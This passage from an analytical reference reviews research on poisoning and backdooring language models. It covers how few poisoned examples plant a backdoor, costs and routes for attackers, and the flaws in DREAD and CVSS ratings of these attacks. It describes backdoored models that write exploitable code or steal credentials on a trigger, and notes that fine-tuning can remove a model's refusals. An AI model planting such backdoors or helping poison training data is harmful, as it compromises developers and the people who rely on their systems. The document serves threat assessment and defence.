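Souly and colleagues also state that they didn't demonstrate an end-to-end attack, because they didn't test whether any of their backdoors would persist through realistic later training. This limitation matters less for a firm that deploys its model straight after fine-tuning.

These reservations limit what anyone can conclude from a number such as 90 or 250, but the evidence still suggests that a large dataset alone is not protection. If a firm doubled its dataset by adding clean examples, it would halve the share of poisoned examples but, on this evidence, barely weaken an attack already in the data.

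### Are larger models easier to poison?

Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments increased model size and the amount of clean data together, so they can't fully separate the two effects. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) kept the datasets the same and changed the model. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which at most 100 (2%) were poisoned. They measured how much each model's score for harmful or biased behaviour changed after fine-tuning.

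In a study by Bowen and colleagues, larger models generally learned the harmful behaviour faster. Google's Gemma-2 family was a likely exception, since its larger versions appeared more resistant. The evidence that larger models learn backdoors faster is weaker than for the other kinds of poisoning in the study, and the researchers call it suggestive but inconclusive.

According to Bowen and colleagues, an earlier study by Wan and colleagues found larger models more susceptible in some settings and less so in others, but it compared only three models, the largest with 11 billion weights. The newer study is much broader, but the researchers used the same learning rate for every open-weight model. Because the learning rate strongly affects how much poison an attack needs, part of the apparent effect of size could come from using a rate that suited some models better than others.

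If the finding holds, it is consistent with the fixed count. Larger models usually train on more data, which might dilute the poison a little, but they also learn more from each example. Souly and colleagues suggest that this extra learning may outweigh the dilution, in which case poisoning would become easier as models and datasets grow.

Bowen and colleagues made five passes through the dataset when training each model, while Souly and colleagues made one. Five passes through 100 poisoned examples expose a model to poison 500 times, so equal numbers of poisoned examples in the two studies don't mean equal exposure. An attacker who contributes data can't choose the number of passes, but benefits if the developer makes several.

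### Poisoned votes and preferences

Two studies found that poisoning the data used for preference training can also work. Rando and Tramèr (2023) planted a backdoor through the judgements used to train a reward model, and Fu and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark for attacks on preference training, including direct preference optimisation. Newer experiments by Hillel and colleagues, which used simulated feedback, suggest that such attacks can also work through ordinary users' votes.

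None of this work shows whether poisoning preference data takes a fixed number of poisoned items or a fixed share of the dataset. Souly and colleagues experimented only on pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and they note that the two preference studies didn't vary the mixture of clean and poisoned data. The fixed count may not carry over to preferences. A supervised example shows the model exactly what to write, whereas a preference only marks one answer as better than another, so the model probably learns less from each poisoned item. In some methods the poison must also act through a reward model. Direct preference optimisation doesn't use one, so results for one kind of method may not hold for the other.

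Whether an attacker needs a fixed share of the votes or a fixed number would matter most for products with many users. Suppose a chatbot's developer trains on ten million votes. If an attacker had to control 1% of them, that would be 100,000 votes, which would take a large organised campaign. If 100 votes were enough regardless of the total, one patient person could cast them. The two rules differ much less for the firm in the running example, which has only 1,000 votes. There, 1% is ten votes, so an attacker who cast 20 would have enough under the first rule but not the second.

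### A hundred mislabelled alerts

Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) also used about 100 poisoned examples in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*. In their hypothetical scenario, a team uses a language model to sort security alerts into malicious ones, which need attention, and benign ones, which the team can dismiss. The researchers created 1,000 simple alerts, added about 100 malicious ones from a user called Alice, all labeled "benign", and fine-tuned two open-weight models on the mixture.

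| Model | Training | Accuracy on ordinary alerts | Alice's malicious alerts dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 18.0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Clean | 96% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Poisoned | 82.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 17.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Clean | 86% | 71% |
| Qwen3-4B | Poisoned | 82.7% | 100% |

After training on clean data, Qwen already dismissed 71% of Alice's malicious alerts, so the poison can account for only the remaining 29 percentage points, compared with 80 for Llama. Karlsen and Eilertsen nevertheless describe the result as a perfect, reliable backdoor.

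A more serious doubt is that both poisoned models may have learned to dismiss every alert, not just Alice's. Before training, Qwen never dismissed one of Alice's alerts, and its accuracy on the ordinary test alerts was 17.3%. If it called every alert malicious, then 17.3% of the ordinary alerts were malicious, and a model that called every alert benign would be right 82.7% of the time. Both poisoned models scored exactly 82.7%. The paper doesn't report how many malicious alerts from other users they caught, which would settle the question.

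A team that tested the filter on a few known attacks would soon notice if it dismissed every alert, but would be much less likely to notice if it dismissed only alerts involving Alice. The experiment is good evidence that 100 bad labels in a small dataset can ruin a classifier, but weak evidence that they can create a precise backdoor. Souly and colleagues ruled out a general change in behaviour by also testing their models with no trigger and with a similar phrase.

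### Ten examples, an hour and less than $100

The lowest count, ten poisoned examples, comes from an informal experiment in July 2026 by Katie Paxton-Fear, a security researcher at the software security company Semgrep and a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University. Paxton-Fear wanted to find out how little harmful data it takes to change a model's behaviour. Digital Trends reports that the first test was harmless: Paxton-Fear fine-tuned an open-weight model to use different JavaScript coding conventions, even when told not to. The second test used the ten poisoned examples to create a backdoor, and the model then reliably wrote code with a flaw that would let an outsider run commands on the user's machine. The whole process took roughly an hour and cost less than $100.

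Ten examples are far fewer than the 50 to 90 in Souly and colleagues' work on GPT-3.5-turbo, but the two results may not conflict. Paxton-Fear controlled the training, and a high learning rate or repeated passes through the data would reduce the number of examples needed. Digital Trends gives neither the size of the training set nor an attack success rate, so readers can't calculate the share of poisoned data or compare "reliably" with an 80% success rate. It also reports that larger models were even easier to compromise, which agrees with Bowen and colleagues, but it gives no figures for this either.

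Other tests suggest that the cost, at least, is typical. The developer slabb reports in *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU* that the security company ProjectDiscovery backdoored a model with 7 billion weights for under $50. In a coding agent, the model behaved normally until a trigger phrase made it steal login details. Bowen and colleagues' training runs took three to nine hours on up to four graphics processors, or at most 36 processor-hours. At an assumed rental price of $1 per processor-hour, a run would cost at most $36.

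Training costs so little partly because few people now adjust all of a model's weights. Bowen and colleagues trained a small set of added weights and stored the original model in a compressed form, so their largest models needed 160 gigabytes of memory and their smallest only 15. A larger model may learn from less poisoned data, but training it takes more equipment.

The time for a successful run also excludes the time spent learning how to do it. Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* describes trying several approaches within a one-day limit, on a model with only 0.6 billion weights. An hour is a plausible estimate for exploitation, in the Common Criteria's sense, by someone who already knows fine-tuning well, but not for a beginner starting from scratch.

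### The cost of reaching a victim

These prices are for making a backdoored model. They are close to what a supplier, who trains and publishes a model, actually spends. They are a much poorer guide to a data contributor's costs, because in that attack the victim pays for the training. The contractor in the running example needs no graphics processor, except perhaps to rehearse on a similar model. The contractor does need to get the job and then get enough poisoned examples through the firm's review.

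Most experiments, including those of Souly and colleagues, Karlsen and Eilertsen, and Paxton-Fear, assume the attacker already has access to the training data and don't count the time, money or effort needed to get it. As ServiceNow describes, an outsider has to get poisoned examples into an open dataset that developers trust. Such a dataset probably has maintainers who look at contributions.

An attacker who supplies a poisoned model also has to get victims to use it. AISLE mentions PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which researchers took a model that gave false information and uploaded it to a public site, where it looked just like the real one. Uploading a model costs almost nothing, but the security blog flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* points out that a maliciously fine-tuned model is a new file with a new hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents.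 People who have set their software to use only the original release are unaffected. The attacker reaches only those who switch to the altered version or who never check which version they have.

The blog was replying to Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), which is more pessimistic about how well anyone can inspect a model. Even so, Semgrep writes that there is no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. If an attack took only $100 and an hour, the lack of a known case would be surprising. Other parts of the attack could take a lot of money or effort, but it could also be that backdoors have gone undetected or that criminals prefer quicker crimes.

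A simple formula shows how much the missing part could matter:

cost per successful attack = (preparation + placement) ÷ chance of success

Preparation covers trial runs and writing the examples, and placement covers getting them into the data. As an invented example, suppose the outsider spends $100 on preparation and $900 worth of time on becoming an accepted contributor to the public dataset. Suppose also that the chance that the firm then picks this dataset, trains on enough of the poisoned examples and ends up with a working backdoor is 2%. The cost per success is $1,000 ÷ 0.02, or $50,000. Free preparation would reduce that by only a tenth, to $45,000, while raising the chance of success to 4% would halve it to $25,000.

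An outsider who doesn't care which firm is affected faces a much lower cost per victim than one targeting a particular company. If 50 firms consider the same dataset and each has a 2% chance of ending up with the backdoor, the outsider can expect one victim for the original $1,000. The formula leaves out the consequences of getting caught, which are serious for a contractor whose name is on the work but minor for someone using an anonymous account.

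The fixed count matters more for placing the poisoned examples than for writing them. Writing 1,800 examples instead of 90 is tedious, but a language model can do most of it. Placing 1,800 in the firm's data would require several contractors to cooperate, or one outsider to supply 12% of the public dataset. Souly and colleagues' result matters mainly because it means one person with limited access can carry out the attack.

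### Does AI make the attack easier?

Governments have warned that AI is reducing the skill attackers need. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) said that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of cyber threats, according to *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026). Uren takes the statement to mean that the agencies no longer think it possible to keep AI's offensive abilities from malicious people. The warning is about cyberattacks, not data poisoning, and nobody seems to have tested how much an AI assistant helps a novice poison a dataset.

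The experiments offer some indirect evidence about the cost of labour, because language models already do much of the writing. Souly and colleagues had one of Anthropic's Claude models produce most of their harmful questions, and used GPT-3.5-turbo to translate the answers for a German backdoor in that same GPT model. Syros and colleagues built the poisoned data for their coding agents with Claude Code. A hundred examples might once have taken a person several days to write, but that labour now costs very little.

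AI can also replace some of the technical knowledge. Fine-tuning a model takes a fairly standard program, which coding agents can write well. The strongest evidence is Claude Opus 4.5's part in discovering Lazarus, although that attack doesn't use poisoned data. A model that can work out a new way to plant a backdoor can probably help somebody repeat a published one. A safety-trained model may refuse to help, but fine-tuning an open-weight model can remove much of its tendency to refuse.

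An assistant helps a supplier most, because the supplier's work before publication is almost entirely technical. It helps the firm's contractor less. It could write the contractor's honest and poisoned examples much faster and explain which kinds of backdoor tend to survive training, but it can't get the contractor a larger share of the assignments or make the firm's supervisor less careful. The outsider's gain falls between the two, because an assistant could also do the honest work that earns a contributor a good reputation. With the invented figures above, an assistant that cut the cost of placement from $900 to $300 and made preparation free would reduce the cost per success from $50,000 to $15,000, though a person would still have to wait for the firm to choose the dataset.

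## What complexity rating has fine-tuning poisoning been given?

Published ratings of the complexity of fine-tuning poisoning range from low to high. The most detailed study, *Securing Educational LLMs* (Zahid, Sewwandi and colleagues, 2025), rates fifty attacks on language models by complexity, then uses DREAD to score the risk each poses to schools and universities. It rates the complexity of fine-tuning poisoning as medium in a table but high in the text, and gives the attack a DREAD score of 8.0 out of 10, which it classes as high risk. The medium rating fits the rest of the paper better, but neither rating accounts for the difficulty of getting poisoned examples into somebody else's dataset.

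### How the researchers found and rated the attacks

Zahid and colleagues began with a systematic literature review, in which researchers set search terms and selection rules in advance. They searched the academic databases Scopus, IEEE Xplore and SpringerLink for work from 2020 to 2024 on the security of large language models and found 1,542 articles. Removing duplicates and screening titles, keywords and abstracts left 816, reading further into the papers left 92, and a final round of selection left 60. A manual search of sources such as MITRE ATLAS and OWASP's documents added ten.

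One selection rule admits preprints, because much recent work appears in that form, but another excludes studies without peer review. The researchers gave their own review 4.5 out of 5 for quality, taking off half a point because they had assessed the quality of the selected studies but not reported the results. Readers therefore can't tell which ratings depend on weak sources.

A literature review is a reasonable way to find attacks, but it doesn't measure how hard they are. Zahid and colleagues didn't carry out any of the attacks. They judged the complexity of each from published descriptions, using three levels:

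- High complexity means that the attacker needs specialised or advanced skills, methods or tools, or in-depth knowledge of the model or the systems it runs on.
- Medium complexity means that the attacker carries out several steps in sequence, without very specialised techniques or tools.
- Low complexity means that the attacker needs only a single step, or little expertise, or no internal knowledge of the model or its systems.

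These definitions overlap. Someone who poisons a dataset in several steps, knowing nothing about the inside of the model, fits both medium and low.

The table rates each attack on required skills, required knowledge, "ease of exploitation" and overall complexity. A low rating for ease of exploitation means an easy attack, despite the column's name. Fine-tuning poisoning is rated medium for skills, low for knowledge, medium for ease of exploitation and medium overall. The table has no column for access, so the ratings don't account for how hard it would be for the firm's contractor to get hired.

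Zahid and colleagues state that their DREAD scores come from subjective observations by security and education experts on their team, and that other experts would probably give different scores. This caveat is sensible, but it doesn't explain why a single team gave the same attack two complexity ratings.

### Two ratings for one attack

Seven of the fifty attacks involve poisoning or backdoors. The exploitability scores below come from the DREAD assessment, where 10 means an easy attack.

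| Attack | Complexity in the table | Complexity in the text | DREAD exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training poisoning | Low | Low | 10 |
| Dataset poisoning | Low | Medium | 10 |
| Fine-tuning poisoning | Medium | High | 7.5 |
| Dataset backdoor | Medium | Medium | 7.5 |
| Pre-trained backdoor | Low | Low | 7.5 |
| Fine-tuned backdoor | High | Medium | 10 |
| Composite backdoor (needs several triggers at once) | High | High | 5 |

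Three of the seven have conflicting ratings. The exploitability scores suggest which rating the researchers intended, because they defined the two scales in similar terms. An exploitability of 5 means the attack takes specialised or advanced skills, which is also part of their definition of high complexity. A score of 7.5 means it takes some skill, and 10 means it takes none or that the attacker can use available tools. High complexity should therefore go with 5, medium with 7.5 and low with 10.

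Compared with the complexity tables, 39 of the fifty attacks follow this pattern, nine are off by one level, and two are off by two levels. One of those two is the square attack, a random search for changes to a model's input, which is rated low complexity but has an exploitability of 5. The other is the fine-tuned backdoor, which is rated high complexity but has an exploitability of 10.

The 7.5 for fine-tuning poisoning therefore supports the medium rating. The 10 for the fine-tuned backdoor looks like a mistake, since it fits neither of that attack's complexity ratings. It is also inconsistent with the backdoor's reproducibility score of 5, which means the attack takes several steps and in-depth knowledge of the model. In the text, Zahid and colleagues write that the attacker needs in-depth knowledge and highly complex skills but call the complexity medium, although by their own definition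 it should be high.

Zahid and colleagues rate the complexity of fine-tuning poisoning as high because the attacker has to know the programming interface of a fine-tuning service, get past the provider's moderation, and make the backdoor effective without making it obvious. These difficulties are plausible, but the evidence cited for them is weak. Zahid and colleagues cite a two-page conference paper from 2022 for the skills involved. They support the claim that such attacks can bypass moderation by citing Zhang and colleagues, who poisoned pre-training data. They also cite Bowen and colleagues for the low rating of pre-training poisoning, although those experiments were on fine-tuning.

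Zahid and colleagues published the study in the journal *High-Confidence Computing* in 2026. In the revised manuscript in the University of Waikato's repository, they kept all three conflicts in the ratings and the same DREAD scores, but made the definitions more specific. For example, a medium attack now takes two or three coordinated steps. They also added a rule that attacks fitting more than one level are rated by whichever criterion is dominant in the literature. This rule could justify an overall rating of medium for an attack with medium skills and low knowledge, but not rating the same attack medium in one place and high in another.

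The revision gives more detail about the DREAD scores. Zahid and colleagues found no case studies or statistics from education to base them on, so they drew on uses of DREAD in other sectors and on discussions with experts. They list subjectivity as a threat to the study's validity and plan to check the scores against institutions' risk reports or surveys.

### Which attacker does each rating describe?

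The conflicts might make sense if the table and the text described different attackers. For fine-tuning poisoning, the text describes a malicious customer of a fine-tuning service, but the table doesn't specify an attacker. The rating could be high for a customer who faces a strict filter and medium for a contributor whose examples nobody checks closely.

This is a possible explanation, but Zahid and colleagues don't offer it, and the low rating for knowledge would also suit many customers. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors through OpenAI's service without knowing how it trained the model. This is evidence against the idea that a customer needs in-depth knowledge, though it doesn't show that every service is easy to fool.

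A difference in attackers can't explain why the fine-tuned backdoor is rated both high and medium. The text describes a supplier who puts a backdoor in a model, uploads it and waits for a developer to download and fine-tune it. The supplier can change the model's weights and structure as well as its training data. The high rating in the table follows directly from this account, and the text describes no other attacker to whom the medium rating could apply.

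The attacker behind the pre-trained backdoor is also a supplier, but gets a low rating in both places. Zahid and colleagues reason that someone with complete control over the data and training needs no internal knowledge or special expertise. This is doubtful, because someone can control training without knowing how to train a model well. It is still reasonable to rate the fine-tuned backdoor as harder, because it has to survive the developer's own fine-tuning, which considerably weakened ordinary backdoors in the experiments by Cui and colleagues and by Zhan and colleagues.

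For the firm with 20,000 examples, the outsider's attack is closest to the dataset backdoor, in which an attacker publishes poisoned data and developers unknowingly train on it. Zahid and colleagues consistently rate its complexity as medium and give it a DREAD score of 7.5. They don't separately rate a contractor who writes part of a private dataset or a user who votes on replies. If the firm looked up "fine-tuning poisoning", it would find an attack on a fine-tuning service, which in this example only the firm itself could carry out.

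### What happens to the DREAD score?

DREAD averages five ratings, which Zahid and colleagues choose from 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10. They give fine-tuning poisoning 7.5 for damage, a level that includes the disclosure of personal information, and 7.5 for affected users, which stands for administrators or senior managers. Reproducibility and exploitability are also 7.5. Discoverability is 10, meaning that an attacker can find the weakness by trial and error or without knowing how the model works inside. The score is then

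(7.5 + 7.5 + 7.5 + 7.5 + 10) ÷ 5 = 8.0

The researchers take their severity bands from NIST's National Vulnerability Database, which classes CVSS 3.0 scores of 4.0 to 6.9 as medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as high and 9.0 to 10.0 as critical. The table below shows the scores recalculated under different assumptions about how hard the attacks are.

| Attack and assumption | Damage | Reproducibility | Exploitability | Affected users | Discoverability | Score |
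|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning poisoning, as published | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 10 | 8.0 (high) |
| Harder to reproduce and exploit | 7.5 | 5 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 | 7.0 (high) |
| Easier to reproduce and exploit | 7.5 | 10 | 10 | 7.5 | 10 | 9.0 (critical) |
| Harder to reproduce, exploit and discover | 7.5 | 5 | 5 | 7.5 | 5 | 6.0 (medium) |
| Fine-tuned backdoor, as published | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 7.0 (high) |
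| Harder to exploit | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 6.0 (medium) |

If fine-tuning poisoning is a high-complexity attack, lowering its reproducibility and exploitability scores to 5 still leaves it in the high band. If it is easy, raising both to 10 makes it critical. Disagreement about difficulty can therefore change the overall score by two points, even though the damage and the number of affected users stay the same.

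The rating also depends on how many factors should change. Zahid and colleagues describe the DREAD factors as independent, but their scales for reproducibility and discoverability refer to knowledge of the model, and their scale for exploitability refers to skill. An assessor who thinks the attack takes deep expertise could reasonably lower all three, which would reduce the rating for fine-tuning poisoning to 6.0, or medium.

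The fine-tuned backdoor would be medium risk under either complexity rating. Lowering exploitability from 10 to 5, to match the high complexity rating in the table, gives a risk score of 6.0. Lowering it to 7.5, to match the medium rating in the text, gives 6.5. The published rating of high risk therefore depends on the exploitability score of 10, which is probably a mistake.

Many of the other attacks also score close to a band boundary. Changing one factor by one step shifts the average by 0.5, which is enough to move 29 of the fifty attacks into a different band. Nine attacks, including the fine-tuned backdoor and pre-training poisoning, score exactly 7.0, and all four attacks that Zahid and colleagues call critical score exactly 9.0.

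One of their worked examples also contains an error. Ransomware, which locks a victim's systems until they pay, scores 10 for damage and affected users and 5 for everything else, an average of 7.0. Zahid and colleagues suggest that criminals who rent ready-made ransomware could reproduce the attack easily, and that raising reproducibility to 10 would give a critical score of 9.5. The correct average is 8.0, which is still high. This error also remains in the revised manuscript.

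### Other published ratings

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, scored 56 attacks with several systems, including DREAD and CVSS 3.1. They got the scores from three AI systems (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI), reviewed the reasoning and averaged the scores. Eight of the attacks are grouped under poisoning and backdoors. The table shows three that are relevant here.

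| Attack | DREAD score | CVSS 3.1 attack complexity | CVSS 3.1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned preference data (Best-of-Venom) | 6.6 (medium) | High | 5.3 (medium) |
| Backdoor in a code-completion model (CodeBreaker) | 7.6 (high) | Low | 8.5 (high) |
| Composite backdoor | 7.0 (high) | High | 7.5 (high) |

Poisoning preference data is the closest of the three to what the firm's user could do, although a user controls much less than an attacker who can edit the dataset. Its CVSS score is low partly because it is based on the attacker having local access, while the other 55 attacks all work over a network. The complexity rating has less effect, since changing it from high to low would raise the score from 5.3 to 6.1, which is still medium.

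Six of the eight attacks in the group have high attack complexity under CVSS. One of the two exceptions is BackdoorLLM, which has the group's highest DREAD and CVSS scores, at 7.8 and 9.3. But BackdoorLLM is a benchmark for studying many backdoor attacks, which can require quite different kinds of access, so a single rating for all of them means little.

Both teams used DREAD to score the composite backdoor and cite the same 2024 paper by Huang and colleagues for it. Zahid and colleagues scored it 5.5 (medium), while Mansour Bahar and Wazan scored it 7.0 (high).

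| DREAD factor | Zahid and colleagues | Mansour Bahar and Wazan |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | 7.5 | 8 |
| Reproducibility | 5 | 8 |
| Exploitability | 5 | 7 |
| Affected users | 5 | 7 |
| Discoverability | 5 | 5 |
| Average | 5.5 | 7.0 |

Reproducibility and exploitability account for two-thirds of the difference. The teams disagree much more about how easy the attack is than about how much damage it does. Some of the disagreement may be due to the setting, since Zahid and colleagues scored attacks on educational institutions, but it is hard to see why a school's model would be so much harder to attack.

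Using AI systems as assessors adds another difficulty. Mansour Bahar and Wazan tested their method on nine known software flaws, and the AI ratings matched the official level of attack complexity for all nine. But the official ratings were public, so the models may have seen them during training, whereas the poisoning attacks had no official ratings. The researchers also corrected the models' misunderstandings of the scoring factors. GPT-4o at first took discoverability to mean how well researchers knew about an attack, and it lowered one score from 8 to 5 after Mansour Bahar and Wazan explained the term.

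In OWASP's Risk Rating Methodology, the skill factor describes the likely attackers, and more skilled attackers make a successful attack more likely. Mansour Bahar and Wazan use this methodology but define the skill factor as the expertise an attack needs. Oddly, they still let a higher number raise the likelihood. They give the preference-data attack 8 out of 10 for skill, so the need for an expert makes it look more likely. Their OWASP results are therefore a poor guide to how easy poisoning is.

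*Mapping LLM Security Landscapes* (2024) also applies OWASP's methodology and rates training-data poisoning as a medium risk and prompt injection as a high one. It bases the medium rating on anonymous internet users being able to spread poisoned datasets, the difficulty of detecting poisoning even afterwards, and a moderate expected impact. The rating measures risk rather than complexity and covers training data in general. It suits the outsider in the running example fairly well but would be a poor estimate for the contractor, who isn't anonymous.

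## Do different scoring systems agree about the same attack?

Different scoring systems often give conflicting results for the same poisoning attack, even when one assessor applies them all with the same judgements. CVSS 3.1, CVSS 4.0 and attack potential each rank the firm's outsider, contractor and user in a different order of difficulty. People and language models that score attacks also disagree with each other, and attack complexity is one of the hardest factors for them to score.

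### Scoring the firm's three attackers

Nobody seems to have published scores for attackers like these, so the scores here are this reference's own, calculated using FIRST's published methods. They all assume the same harm, so any difference between them comes from the difficulty of the attack. In each case, the attacker plants a backdoor that makes the assistant approve any refund. This causes high harm to integrity, none to confidentiality or availability, and none outside the firm's own system.

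| | Outsider | Contractor | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network: contributes online | Network: delivers work online | Network: uses the assistant online |
| Attack complexity, version 3.1 | High: the firm has to pick the dataset | Low: the firm ordered the examples for training | High: the model has to write replies worth voting for |
| Attack complexity, version 4.0 | Low: no built-in defence to get round | Low: the same | Low: the same |
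| Attack requirements, version 4.0 | Present: the firm has to pick the dataset | None | Present: the model has to write suitable replies |
| Privileges required | None: anyone can contribute | Low: an account for submitting examples | None: anyone can open an account |
| User interaction | None: the firm's choice already counts above | None: training on this data is routine | None: the same |
| **CVSS 3.1 score** | **5.9 (medium)** | **6.5 (medium)** | **5.9 (medium)** |
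| **CVSS 4.0 score** | **8.2 (high)** | **7.1 (high)** | **8.2 (high)** |

The contractor gets the highest score in version 3.1 and the lowest in version 4.0, because the two versions weight the obstacles differently. For an attack with no other obstacles, high complexity lowers the 3.1 score by 1.6 points, and requiring low privileges lowers it by 1.0. In version 4.0, an attack requirement lowers the score by 0.5, and requiring low privileges lowers it by 1.6. A team that switched from 3.1 to 4.0 would therefore reverse its ranking of the same attacks.

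The outsider and the user get the same scores in both versions of CVSS, although the outsider writes whole examples and the user only prompts and votes. CVSS has no metric for how much of the data an attacker controls.

Under the Common Criteria's general methodology, a higher total means a harder attack.

| Factor | Outsider | Contractor | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 4: up to a month to become an accepted contributor | 1: up to a week to write the examples | 4: up to a month of prompting and voting |
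| Expertise | 3: proficient in fine-tuning | 3: the same | 3: the same |
| Knowledge | 0: the dataset is public | 3: the firm's instructions to its contractors | 0: anyone can study the assistant |
| Window of opportunity | 10: difficult, since it depends on the firm's choice | 4: moderate, since it takes the job | 1: easy, since it takes only an account |
| Equipment | 0: an ordinary computer | 0: the same | 0: the same |
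| **Total** | **17 (Moderate)** | **11 (Enhanced-Basic)** | **8 (Basic)** |

By this method, the user's attack is the easiest and the outsider's is the hardest. The outsider's total depends heavily on the 10 points for opportunity. An assessor who thought the window of opportunity was moderate would give 4 points instead, lowering the total to 11, the same as the contractor's.

All of these scores also assume that the attack works. This may overestimate what the user can do, because Hillel and colleagues used votes to plant false facts, not a backdoor that approves refunds. None of the three systems has a way to record that an attack might be impossible.

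### How much does one choice matter?

The table shows how scores differ when two assessors disagree only about whether attack complexity is low or high. The example attack happens over a network, does high damage to integrity alone and needs no user interaction. The AIVSS scores are calculated from the CVSS 4.0 scores and assume an agent with a factor sum of 5, the default threat multiplier and no protections.

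| Privileges required | Complexity | CVSS 3.1 | CVSS 4.0 | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Low | 7.5 (high) | 8.7 (high) | 9.3 (critical) |
| None | High | 5.9 (medium) | 8.2 (high) | 9.1 (critical) |
| Low | Low | 6.5 (medium) | 7.1 (high) | 8.5 (high) |
| Low | High | 5.3 (medium) | 6.0 (medium) | 7.9 (high) |

In version 3.1, the harm contributes 3.6 points in every row, and exploitability accounts for the rest. Complexity affects the score less when the attacker also needs privileges, because the formula multiplies the factors. The opposite is true in version 4.0, which relies on expert rankings instead.

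For this agent, AIVSS narrows the gap between the two scores from 1.1 points (7.1 versus 6.0) to 0.6 and puts both attacks in the same band. Disagreements about complexity therefore matter less to the final rating, but a firm also gets little credit for making an attack harder unless it claims that credit through the mitigation factor.

### Is the decision to train part of the attack?

A poisoned dataset does no harm until somebody trains a model on it. In the scores above, the firm's choice of dataset counts as a condition the outsider can't control, but an assessor could also count it as user interaction, since somebody at the firm has to take part.

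FIRST has changed which metric covers an attack's need for the victim to act. CERT/CC's *Attack Complexity*, a page from a US centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, reproduces an early definition under which an attack was complex if it worked only when the victim did something, such as opening an email. Debricked's *The CVSS score gets updated to CVSS v4.0* explains that user interaction became a separate metric in version 3. FIRST's example for version 3.1 is an attack that works only while an administrator is installing an application, which is quite similar to loading a dataset into a training program.

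CVSS version 4.0 adds a metric for attack requirements, which Tenable's *CVSSv4 Is Coming* illustrates with a file-transfer program that is vulnerable only if its owner has switched on a certain protocol. The firm's use of a particular dataset could be a similar condition.

An assessor who prefers user interaction still has to decide whether it is passive or active. The Eclipse Foundation lists putting a file in a specific place as an example of active interaction, which suggests that loading a dataset is also active. Debricked's test is whether an educated user could recognise the action as part of an attack. Downloading a popular dataset doesn't look suspicious, so the interaction is passive by that test.

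| How the assessor treats the firm's choice of dataset | CVSS 3.1 | CVSS 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes it for granted | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Counts it as a condition | 5.9 | 8.2 |
| Counts it as user interaction | 6.5 | 7.1 (passive) or 6.9 (active) |
| Counts it as both | 5.3 | 6.0 (passive) |

An assessor could even defend the top row, because FIRST tells assessors using version 3.1 to assume the target has any configuration the attack needs. That rule makes sense for a setting that many customers use, but it is less convincing here, because the firm could choose from many public datasets and the outsider has poisoned only one.

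The bottom row is the hardest to defend because it counts a single obstacle twice. Of the other two, scoring the obstacle as a condition seems better if the outsider waits for someone to use the dataset. Scoring it as user interaction is better if the outsider has to persuade the firm's staff to download it.

### Does a data filter raise the complexity?

Suppose one contractor has planted 90 poisoned examples among the 4,000, and the firm checks 100 of the 4,000 at random. The check has about a 90% chance of including at least one poisoned example. If the reviewer would recognise it, the check clearly makes the contractor's attack harder.

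The base score still doesn't change, because under FIRST's rules a single firm's defences count only in the environmental adjustment. If the firm sets attack complexity to high in that adjustment, the contractor's score falls from 6.5 to 5.3 in CVSS 3.1 and from 7.1 to 6.0 in CVSS 4.0.

This division works well for a product that thousands of customers install, each with different defences, but badly for a training pipeline that exists at only one firm. The firm built the check and the pipeline together, so an assessor could reasonably call the check a built-in defence and include it in the base score.

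A fine-tuning service is a clearer case because its provider runs the same filter on every customer's data, but a filter alone doesn't make attack complexity high. In the latest wording that CERT/CC reproduces, complexity is low if the attack needs no "target-specific circumvention". A filter that looks for insults wouldn't slow down an attacker whose examples are all polite, so complexity would stay low. It would be high if the attacker had to study the filter and rewrite the examples to get past it. FIRST doesn't say how many poisoned examples a filter must catch for complexity to be high, so two assessors who know exactly how well a filter performs could still disagree.

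Such a filter wouldn't change the outsider's version 4.0 score of 8.2. The outsider's attack already has a requirement, and version 4.0 groups attacks with either obstacle together with attacks that have both.

### Can one score cover every poisoning attack?

CVSS rates a flaw in a particular product, whereas fine-tuning poisoning is a method usable against many products. Even if the only harm is always high damage to integrity, a network attack can score from 4.8 to 7.5 in version 3.1, depending on its complexity, whether it requires user interaction, and whether the attacker needs low privileges or none.

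The harm varies even more. A backdoor that let an attacker read, change and delete everything in the system could score 9.8. *Beyond CVSS* (Barlow, 2026) discusses a model that produces hateful language on demand. No data leaks, nobody misuses a tool and the system keeps running, so CVSS has no technical impact to measure. Under its formula, an attack with no impact scores 0 however easy it is. Barlow, who writes for the bug-bounty company Intigriti, recommends a separate severity scale for such cases, based on the harm to the customer. Some assessors would avoid the 0 by counting any unwanted change to a model's behaviour as a loss of integrity, so two assessors could score the same attack differently.

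FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) allows several base scores for one vulnerability, for example when its effects differ between platforms. A firm could likewise publish a separate poisoning score for each kind of attacker and planted behaviour, along with the individual metric values. An entry such as "Contractor, refund backdoor, 7.1" is much more useful than "fine-tuning poisoning, 7.1".

### Testing four systems on 56 attacks

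Mansour Bahar and Wazan tested whether the scoring systems suit attacks on language models at all. They had three AI systems score 56 attacks, eight from each of seven groups, using SSVC as well as CVSS 3.1, DREAD and OWASP's methodology. The table shows the averaged results for the group on poisoning and backdoors.

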